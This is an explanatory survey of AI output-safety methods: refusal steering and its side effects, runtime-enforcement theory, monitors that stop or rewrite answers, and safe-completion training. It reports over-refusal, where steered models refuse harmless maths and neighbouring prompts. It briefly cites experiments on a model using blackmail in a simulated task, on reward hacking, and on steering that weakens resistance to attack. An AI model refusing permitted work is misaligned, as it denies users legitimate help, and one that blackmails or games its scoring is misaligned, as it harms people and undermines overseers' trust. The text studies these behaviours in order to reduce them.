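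CAST checks its condition only when it first reads the prompt, so it cannot react if the answer later becomes harmful, according to an appendix to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The appendix also warns that results are highly sensitive to the chosen settings. For example, when Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on three models, it scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, apparently because it mistook them for malicious requests. An operator who relied on the over-refusal test XSTest would have missed the problem, since one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, still answered 90% of the safe prompts in that test, compared with 92.4% before steering.

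AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no on-off switch. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

AlphaSteer first finds directions in which a sample of harmless activations is close to zero, and restricts $\Delta$ to act only on those directions. It then fits $\Delta$ so that, for malicious prompts, $\Delta h$ is close to the refusal vector. Across the three models, it stopped between 92% and 98% of attacks on average and kept overall usefulness within two points of the unsteered model. Constant steering of Llama 3.1 8B stopped every attack, but the model answered only 4% of the safe XSTest prompts. AlphaSteer's protection of new harmless requests depends on their activations being similar to those in the sample.

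### Steering towards a safer answer

Steering can also aim to produce a safe answer rather than a refusal. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) made a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting average activations on unsafe text from those on safe text. In its best results with Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers fell to zero in all three categories tested, from starting rates between 80% and 92.5%.

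The quality of those answers depended on which safe text went into the vector. Coherence scores fell by 33% to 41% when the vector was built with harmless questions written to match the harmful ones. With general instructions, coherence improved in one category and fell by 7% and 15% in the other two. Some of the safety gain with the matched questions may therefore have come from answers that made little sense. These tests used harmful questions, so they don't show how much less useful the model would be to legitimate users.

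Activation capping intervenes only when an activation leaves a safe range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to conversations in which a model drifted away from its usual role as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the axis is the difference between the model's average activation as an assistant and its average activation when playing other roles. If $v$ is this direction scaled to length one and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted value along it, capping amounts to:

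$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Capping leaves an activation above the limit unchanged and moves one below it just far enough to reach the limit. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. Capping reduced the harmful behaviour when the researchers replayed the same user messages, though a real user might have replied differently to a better answer. Capping is closer to a useful middle response than a refusal would be, because the conversation can continue.

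### One direction, several behaviours

Steering is attractive because it is reversible and appears precise. An operator can apply a different vector to each request, adjust its strength or remove it. Removing the vector does not undo its effects on the current conversation, because the text the steered model has already written remains in the prompt. An operator can also easily assume that steering is precise before testing it. Anthropic listed steering vectors among its planned hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's help with AI development and expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended limit, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

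Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested how precise steering is. They used 17 datasets covering seven areas:

- harmfulness
- bias
- hallucination, or making unsupported statements
- social behaviours, such as flattery and needlessly prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- honesty and factual accuracy
- moral and political judgement

In one study, researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to show less bias, hallucinate less or comply with harmful requests. After each intervention, they measured changes in the other areas.

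The study compared five methods. Three of them, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector to the activations but differ in how they find it and where they add it. DIM removes the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction, and ACE does the same and then adds a constant correction. For a direction $u$ of length one, the removal step is:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Siu and colleagues call unintended changes entanglement and measure them by the root mean square of the changes in scores on the $n$ datasets outside the steered area:

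$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring makes improvements count as much as declines and gives large changes extra weight. But if one of ten scores changed by 30 points and the others stayed the same, entanglement would be only about 9.5.

Steering models to comply with harmful requests changed their results in nearly every other area, though results on a test of expert-level reasoning stayed largely the same. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most on average, and some social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%. Steering to reduce hallucination had opposite side effects on two models, moving Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

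DIM and ACE were usually the most effective at changing harmfulness and bias, but no method worked well everywhere. In 9 of 44 reported combinations of method, target and model, the steered behaviour itself got worse on average. For hallucination, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was above one in only 2 of 15 combinations.

Siu and colleagues normally excluded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering generally reduced the side effects while remaining effective, but it did badly on bias. The bias questions probably resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, so it intervened too often. It also failed to prevent some serious side effects. For example, when it was used to reduce one type of hallucination in Llama,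 the model became more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The harmfulness experiments made models less safe, so they do not directly measure the side effects of steering towards refusal. Ong and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviours and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. On average, each steered behaviour affected 22 to 33 others. Significant changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale.

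Side effects also depend on which behaviour the operator steers. Let $v_A$ be the vector for behaviour A and $w_B$ the weights later layers use to detect behaviour B. In a linear model, steering A changes B in proportion to $w_B \cdot v_A$, while steering B changes A in proportion to $w_A \cdot v_B$. The two products can have opposite signs. In one of Ong and colleagues' models, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

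For this reason, checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions is a poor safety test. It gives the same result whichever of the two behaviours the operator steers, and the best version of the test explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a vector would change over the next few layers and how that would affect each behaviour. For the largest predicted effects, they correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

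*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures which directions are damaging to disturb and selects the least disruptive change that achieves a given amount of steering.

### Costs that standard tests miss

Strong constant steering often does obvious damage. Other methods can look harmless in general tests but fail on requests close to the ones they are meant to stop. For each model, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 prompts that had previously produced harmful answers. For each prompt, it adds 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that share its structure or some of its words. It also tests each model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One of the methods tested, AdaSteer, adjusts its strength according to signs of harmfulness in the activations.

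| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmless answered | Gemma 3 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Constant steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
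| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |

CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model answered fell by 26 percentage points. MMLU measures whether steering damages general knowledge, but it contains few questions likely to trigger an unnecessary refusal. The small loss on MMLU also suggests that CAST's failure on mathematics in Sheng and colleagues' tests may have come from the settings they used. AlphaSteer did worse here than in its developers' tests, lowering Gemma's MMLU score by 10.2 points.

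If every non-refusal counts as a full answer, constant steering on Gemma left about 16% of the harm and destroyed 71% of the usefulness, so $g + h$ is about 0.87, only slightly better than blocking at random. For AdaSteer on the same model, the sum is about 0.27. These estimates apply only to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and losses across all traffic would probably be smaller.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied the opposite use of steering, which is to reduce over-refusal. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

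- General specificity means keeping fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means keeping closely related behaviour, in this case the refusal of ordinary harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means keeping that related behaviour when conditions change, including under deliberate attack.

One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before steering, Llama 3.2 3B answered 68% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Four of the methods raised this to between 96% and 100%. General abilities declined significantly with only one method on one model. Changes in safety on ordinary harmful requests ranged from an improvement of 5 percentage points to a decline of 10.

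Under attack, however, every method made every model easier to misuse, even when the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve refusals. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken resistance to attack most. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless purposes, such as a particular output format, can also weaken safety. An operator therefore needs to repeat attack tests after adding any steering vector, even one unrelated to safety.

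## Rewriting, redacting and regenerating text

Rewriting works on the text, so it needs no access to a model's logits or activations, and an operator who keeps both versions can see exactly what changed. The main difficulty is that a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so changing one part of an answer can leave the rest wrong or meaningless.

### Five ways to edit an answer

An answer is a sequence of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$. An editor can change it in five ways, where $u$ is new text that the editor supplies:

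| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut off after token $i$ | $t_1 \dots t_i$ |
| Delete tokens $i$ to $j$ | $t_1 \dots t_{i-1}\; t_{j+1} \dots t_n$ |
| Insert $u$ after token $i$ | $t_1 \dots t_i\; u\; t_{i+1} \dots t_n$ |
| Replace tokens $i$ to $j$ with $u$ | $t_1 \dots t_{i-1}\; u\; t_{j+1} \dots t_n$ |
| Regenerate after token $i$ | $t_1 \dots t_i$, then a new ending that the model writes |

Redaction is a deletion that leaves a visible mark, such as a black bar.

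Deleting, inserting or replacing text leaves the later tokens unchanged, although the model chose them to follow the original text. If an editor deletes the name of a medicine, the next sentence may still tell the reader to take half as much of it. Regeneration avoids this mismatch because the model writes a new ending to fit what remains. But it discards any good text after the cut, and the new ending may be harmful too. An editor can also insert text while the model is still writing, and the model then continues from the inserted words.

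### What an editor can enforce

Computer scientists in a field called runtime enforcement worked out what monitors and editors can achieve long before today's language models. A monitor watches a program's actions one at a time and intervenes before the program breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that can only stop the program. One of them enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything and switches to another state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

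Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program cannot repair once it has broken them. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the sequence of actions $\sigma$ obeys the rule, a safety property satisfies

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(\sigma\tau) \quad \text{for every continuation } \tau$$

A monitor cannot observe a program's future actions, and the program may stop at any moment. The monitor must therefore forbid every sequence of actions that currently breaks the rule, even if the next action would have corrected the violation. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service because the seller may stop.

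Many sensible rules about text are not safety properties. Suppose any answer giving a dose must also state the daily maximum. An answer that has so far given only the dose breaks the rule, but the next sentence may fix it. A monitor that can only stop the answer must either cut off good answers at the dose or risk leaving the reader with a dose and no maximum. A monitor that can edit the answer can hold the dose back until the maximum appears, or add the missing sentence.

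In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they call edit automata. In their example, customers at a market must pay for any apples they take. When a customer takes apples, the edit automaton holds that action back. If the customer pays next, it lets both actions through together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Enforcing this rule requires a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions.

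Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for any such monitor:

- Soundness means that every output an outsider can observe obeys the rule.
- Transparency means that a sequence which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

How much an editor can enforce depends on how strictly it must meet the second requirement. Under the strict version, it must output each action of an acceptable sequence before considering the next. If the program can take any actions in any order, an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like a monitor that can only stop the program. Under the looser version, the output only has to be equivalent to the input, and an edit automaton can enforce any rule that an algorithm can check. It does this by withholding actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releasing them.

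The editor's extra power therefore depends on delay. A service that shows each token as soon as the model writes it loses that power, because it cannot take back what the user has read. A buffer like the one in CARE restores some of it. Delay is harder with software agents, which often need the result of one action before they can choose the next.

The result for the looser version assumes that an algorithm can check the rule, so it does not get around Amer and colleagues' theorem. Limited memory also restricts what an editor can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the regular properties, which are the rules that a finite-state machine can check. If a sequence never becomes acceptable again, the all-purpose editor outputs only its longest acceptable beginning. In a hospital,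 such an editor would block every doctor's later drug requests once one doctor left out a required entry.

*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* identifies a gap between the edit automata that people can write and those that the theorems construct. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) reports a related criticism, that soundness and transparency do not specify how far an editor should change a bad sequence. A system that replaced every harmful answer with the same refusal and left all other answers unchanged would meet both requirements. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer rewriting to blocking, and the choice depends on how much of the answer's usefulness the rewrite preserves.

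### Stopping an answer midway

The simplest edit is to cut an answer off while the model is writing it. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), built a monitor that judges each token as it appears and stops the answer once it has judged $k$ tokens harmful. They labelled every answer token in about 29,000 prompt-and-answer pairs and trained the monitor on 80% of the pairs. Their largest monitor took slightly less time to judge a token than a model of the same size took to write one, so it could run alongside the model with a delay of one token.

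They compared it with a detector of the same size that had learned only from complete answers.

| Detector (7 billion parameters) | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete answers, run at the end | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Trained on complete answers, run midway | 98.4% | 63.2% |
| Trained on tokens, run midway | 97.2% | 97.7% |

The detector trained on complete answers stopped more than a third of harmless answers when it ran during generation. It had not learned to judge unfinished text, and each new token was another chance for a false alarm. An operator can adjust the new monitor through $k$. In the tests, a higher $k$ raised the proportion of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the proportion of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. Automated moderation services and a language model supplied the labels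 behind these figures, and the test answers came from the same collection as the training data.

The monitor needed only 18% of the tokens on average, and it caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10%. But stopping early is not necessarily a good middle response. If harm and usefulness are both spread evenly through an answer, cutting it off after 18% leaves 18% of the harm and removes 82% of the usefulness. Then $g + h = 1$, which is no better than random blocking.

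Cutting off an answer does better only if the useful part comes first. In one published example, the answer explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then gives a step-by-step guide that begins with the word "However". Cutting the answer at that word would keep the legitimate content and remove the instructions. But across the dataset, harmful words were spread roughly evenly through the harmful answers.

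### Finding and replacing the unsafe words

In a more selective system, a guard detects that a text is unsafe, the system locates the words responsible, an editor changes them, and a guard checks the new version. If that version fails, the system can edit it again or block it.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested these steps with LLaDA-Guard, a guard built on a diffusion language model that can fill in masked words anywhere in a text. They edited users' prompts rather than models' answers, and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The guard scores a text by comparing how probable it would be as unsafe text and as safe text:

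$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

A positive score means that the guard considers the text unsafe. To locate the words responsible, the program masks each token $i$ in turn and recalculates the score, giving $s^{(-i)}$. The drop in the score measures how much that token contributed:

$$\Delta_i = s - s^{(-i)}$$

The program then masks the tokens with the largest drops and has the model fill the gaps as if the text were safe. A separate guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, checks the result, and the program masks more tokens until this guard accepts the prompt or the editing budget runs out.

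At the largest budget, this method made an average of 60.7% of prompts acceptable to the second guard. The rate was 99% on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat (a set of real chatbot conversations) and 17% on OpenAI's moderation test set. XSTest's prompts are probably easier to repair because they are short and often depend on a single word. Masking located unsafe words better than the guard's attention weights did. The attention method made 53.0% of prompts acceptable with the same guard and 41% to 52% with the others.

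Finding the right words to edit is difficult because guards often react to a phrase instead of the whole request. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts gradually from left to right, many guards' estimated probability of harm jumped from low to near certainty at a single fragment, such as "credit card details". An editor that relies on such a guard may remove the fragment and leave the harmful purpose intact.

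The final check can also make mistakes. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe answers first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge only the answer. When the prompt was unsafe, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. A guard like Qwen3Guard might reject a properly repaired answer because the user's question was harmful. Hiding the question would prevent this error, but the guard would then miss attacks such as the riddle about "winter's breath", where the answer looks harmless on its own.

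### An edit that leaves the danger in place

Suppose a model writes that bleach mixed with ammonia gives off a poisonous gas, and a guard flags the words "a poisonous gas". The table shows what different edits could produce.

| Edit | Possible result |
|---|---|
| None | Bleach mixed with ammonia gives off a poisonous gas. |
| Deletion | Bleach mixed with ammonia gives off. |
| Redaction | Bleach mixed with ammonia gives off █████. |
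| Replacement with safe-sounding words | Bleach mixed with ammonia gives off a clean smell. |
| Regeneration after "ammonia" | Bleach mixed with ammonia is a combination to avoid. |

The deletion is obviously broken and the redaction obviously incomplete, so a reader can tell that something is missing. The replacement is false, but it reads well and contains no alarming words, so a guard could easily accept it. Someone who asked about cleaning a bathroom might now try the mixture, which makes this edit worse than a refusal ($h > 1$ in the loss model).

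The replacement does not stop an attacker either. Someone who asked how to make a poisonous gas knows what they asked, and the answer still includes the two products to combine, so residual harm is close to 100%. Regeneration gives honest readers a true answer, but that answer also includes both products.

To reduce the harm, the editor would have to remove the name of at least one product, which would make the warning useless. The harm and the usefulness depend on the same words, so no edit can separate them. Rewriting is more likely to work when they are in different parts of the text, as when an answer explains how a type of fraud works and then adds a script for committing it.

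An edit can also change the subject entirely. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a request to "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new request is harmless, but a novelist wanting plot ideas would get an answer to a question they didn't ask. A safety check alone cannot catch such errors, so the system would also have to compare the meaning of the two versions and check that any new claims are true.

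### Rewriting until the answer passes

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested a full rewriting loop on answers from four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. Of 4,276 answers, 426 (10%) had an overall score below the threshold of 7. The researchers tried three ways of repairing these, each with up to three attempts:

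- Block-and-retry discards the answer and asks the same model again without telling it what was wrong.
- Server rewriting gives the answer and its scores to a separate model tuned for safety.
- Self-repair returns the scores and comments to the original model, which revises its own answer.

GPT-5.2 rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original answers averaged 4.70.

| Method | Repaired, judged on all eight qualities | Repaired, judged on five qualities | Usefulness |
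|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Server rewriting | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

Server rewriting repaired almost twice as many answers as block-and-retry but lowered the usefulness score by 22.3%. Because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0, this is about 28% of the largest possible drop.

The paper highlights self-repair's 86.6% repair rate "with no significant utility loss". That rate covers five qualities and excludes transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which most answers failed whatever the model did. Block-and-retry repaired 79.8% on the same five, so feedback added about 7 percentage points. The significance test for utility compared self-repair with block-and-retry rather than with the original answers, although self-repair's average utility was slightly higher than that of the original answers. Self-repair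 failed on 169 answers and made 21 of them worse.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the product, and they judged success with their own scoring system. Both rewriting methods also received feedback from that system, which gave them an advantage over block-and-retry on its scores. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may be biased and call for a comparison with human experts.

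These results are also weak evidence about dangerous content. Only 0.9% of all answers, or about 38, failed on safety, so at most about one in eleven of the 426 answers sent for repair were unsafe. Code made up 175 of the 426, and code that endangers no one may still do badly on qualities such as citing sources or including diverse perspectives. The experiment mostly measured whether a rewriter could meet a broad quality standard, so its repair rates cannot be used to estimate how much harm remains after rewriting.

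Verma and colleagues also tested agents that use software tools, in 400 scenarios with each of the four models. Without a guard, the agents carried out unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs. Checking each action before it ran reduced this to 7.7%. Letting the agent also revise its plan after a blocked action reduced it to 7.1%, but this further drop was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from blocking individual actions, which can leave the agent free to finish the task another way. Task completion stayed at about 71% throughout. Agents tried to revise a plan 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe action.

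### Inserted text and regenerated text

A system can also redirect a model while it is writing, by having it regenerate a passage or by inserting text for it to continue from. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, tested insertion with a system called SafeNudge. A small classifier reads the model's activations as the model writes. If the classifier detects unsafe text, the program inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, that begins "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response" and includes a promise of a safe correction. The program then repeats the last few words of the answer so that the visible text continues smoothly.

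A test of SafeNudge used 260 harmful requests and simulated a successful attack by making each answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". SafeNudge reduced the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 55.4% to 25.0%, while perplexity rose only from 5.4 to 6.6. A version of FUDGE, an older method that adjusts token probabilities, left 45.4% of answers unsafe and raised perplexity to 20.2. SafeNudge reduced fluency more in ordinary instruction-following tasks, raising perplexity from 10.5 to 14.5, and performance fell by about 5%. Each token also took about a third longer to generate.

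With an uncensored version of the same model, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. An inserted apology probably works by triggering behavior learned in safety training, so it has less effect on a model that has lost that behavior. As with the criticism that CARE inserts, some of the improvement may have come from refusals.

Reasoning models offer another place to intervene, because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. In one set of experiments, researchers compared three ways of editing it:

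- Substitution replaced a telltale phrase with a prepared sentence.
- Random insertion added prepared sentences at random points, spaced on average about a tenth of the chain apart, without trying to detect anything.
- Resampling went back to just before a telltale phrase and had the model write a new continuation, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appeared.

The researchers tried to change five kinds of behaviour, including stopping a model from using blackmail in a simulated task and making a model comply with harmful requests. Random insertion generally worked best. Substitution was competitive only in the experiment on reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored. Resampling was ineffective in all five cases. It usually removed the telltale phrase within one or two attempts, but the model then expressed the same intention in different words.

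CARE's results were similar, since rolling back and resampling achieved much less than inserting a criticism. Retrying without feedback did better in Verma and colleagues' tests, but the model started again from the beginning in those tests. After a short rollback, the remaining text still leads the model to continue in a similar way, and inserted text can change that.

Random insertion of foreign text changes every chain of thought, including those that would have led to safe answers, and the experiments did not measure how this affected ordinary work. Substitution depends on a list of phrases that can easily miss a paraphrase. Of 30 cases where substitution failed to make a model comply with a harmful request, 83% occurred because the list missed the model's wording, such as "decline" where the list had "refuse". In the other 17%, the edited reasoning was compliant but the final answer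 did not follow it. In several of these, the model completed the task in its chain of thought and then refused in the answer.

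## Partial answers in place of refusals

A model can also learn during training to write a graded answer itself, so no other system has to edit it afterwards. OpenAI introduced this method, called safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety policy allows and leaves out the rest. OpenAI's test of the method against refusal training is the most direct published comparison between graded answers and refusals.

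### Judging the answer instead of the user

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* opens with a user asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing a Fourth of July show, working on a school project or building explosives. A model trained on refusals either complies fully or refuses, so it must infer the user's intent from the prompt.

OpenAI tested o3, a reasoning model trained on refusals, with a technical version of the question, which asked for the current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 gave full specifications. It refused when a reworded prompt requested the same figures but asked how to light the charge "at a distance". Full answers to the two prompts would have been equally dangerous, but the second prompt sounded more suspicious.

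GPT-5 withheld all the figures when given the first wording. It named the relevant safety standards, suggested asking the manufacturer for a data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. This is close to a refusal with an alternative. A licensed technician might still find the response useful, because the data sheet would contain the missing figures.

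OpenAI changed its policy along with its training. Its rules on illicit behaviour used to be based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but are now based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. Intent still matters if the user states it. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

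### The two training stages

In the supervised stage, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the remaining chains of thought and answers from the original prompt alone, so it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

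An earlier version of this procedure taught models to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives them three options:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, with high-level guidance but no operational detail, if the policy restricts the content without forbidding it outright.
- A refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if the model cannot safely help even in part.

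The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score $u$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = u \cdot s$$

A severe violation of the policy scores 0 for safety, full compliance scores 1, and mild or borderline violations score in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives.

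Suppose complete instructions for something dangerous have usefulness $u = 1$ and safety $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $u = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a safe overview has $u = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

The formula also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation, although OpenAI describes the goal as maximum helpfulness with strict adherence to policy. A more detailed answer with $u = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ would earn 0.63, slightly more than the overview. The formula cannot favour a severe violation, because a safety score near zero keeps the reward near zero however helpful the answer is. Training on this reward might therefore remove severe violations but leave mild ones.

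### The comparison with refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports two comparisons. The first was a controlled experiment in which OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The second compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

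OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had each model answer every prompt four times. A language model judged whether each answer was safe under the relevant policy and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The grading model also sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, where dual-use prompts have unclear intent and could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The table shows how safe-completion training changed the results.

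| Intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The safety gain on dual-use prompts probably came mostly from cases like the firework question, where a refusal-trained model would have complied in full. That gain is evidence that a partial answer can be safer than a full one, which few people would dispute. The results on malicious prompts better test whether partial answers beat refusals, because a refusal-trained model refuses most of those prompts.

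In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on malicious prompts increased greatly, while safety stayed about the same. But on the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a response that offers safety education scores 2, and one that partly answers the question or provides concrete alternatives scores 3. A model could therefore gain one or two points by refusing more constructively, without revealing anything the user asked for. The classifier also tended to label ambiguous prompts as malicious, so some of the extra help may have gone to legitimate users.

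OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer. They did not see OpenAI's policy and judged safety for themselves.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than its rival | Average safety (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% | 2.51 |
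| Controlled, safe completion | 90% | 53% | 2.57 |
| o3 | 85% | 32% | 2.46 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% | 2.59 |

Average safety improved only slightly, but the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the gains of 9 and 10 points cannot be attributed to safe-completion training alone. Also, o3 had probably learned from the older policy. The controlled experiment removes most of these differences, so it is better evidence, though its safety gains were smaller. But it changed both training stages at once, so it cannot show whether the three response options or the new reward mattered more.

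### Whether partial answers inform attackers

A partial answer can be pleasant to read, but a malicious user can still learn something from it, and would learn almost nothing from a firm refusal. Uppaal and colleagues' grader judged high-level answers unsafe about as often as direct ones. They also found that models were less consistently safe when asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when asked for plans and procedures. An explanation of why something fails can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions.

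OpenAI replies that safe-completion models make milder mistakes. A language model that did not see the content policy rated the harmfulness of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both comparisons, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were more often rated negligible or low. On malicious prompts, the clearest change was a fall in highly harmful answers.

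The most detailed figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks. On these, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all its answers that were moderately or highly harmful was at least 65% lower than o3's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

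The share of failures that are severe could fall just because a model added many mild ones. OpenAI therefore also calculated severity as a share of all answers, and again found a shift from more severe to less severe harm. But the controlled experiment showed a small loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably of low severity. Some prompts that would have been refused may have received partial answers that revealed slightly too much, as the objection predicts.

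The severity ratings also leave out answers that the policy counts as safe, so they would miss an overview that the policy wrongly permits and that helps a criminal. The human reviewers were not applying the policy, so they could have objected to such answers. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and a reviewer without specialist knowledge may not recognise which detail an attacker lacks.

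Automated ratings may also be too lenient. When Uppaal and colleagues' grader made errors on ambiguous prompts, it was usually too lenient. OpenAI used a different grader, so its error could be smaller or larger. Both studies rated answers one at a time, so neither measured what an attacker could piece together from several.

The severity data are a good reply if the alternative is a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies in full, as o3 did, but a weaker one if it is a system that blocks reliably, since even a mild failure reveals more than a block does. A reliable blocking system is the relevant comparison for the most dangerous subjects, where blocking is better under the loss model even at very low levels of suspicion.

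### Later models

OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, keep the term "safe completion" but do not repeat the comparison with refusals. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports "not_unsafe", the proportion of answers that do not break policy. On difficult prompts about violent illicit behaviour, this proportion rose from 95.5% for GPT-5.1 to 97.9% for GPT-5.5. The main measure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", which requires that neither the model's response nor its actions break policy.

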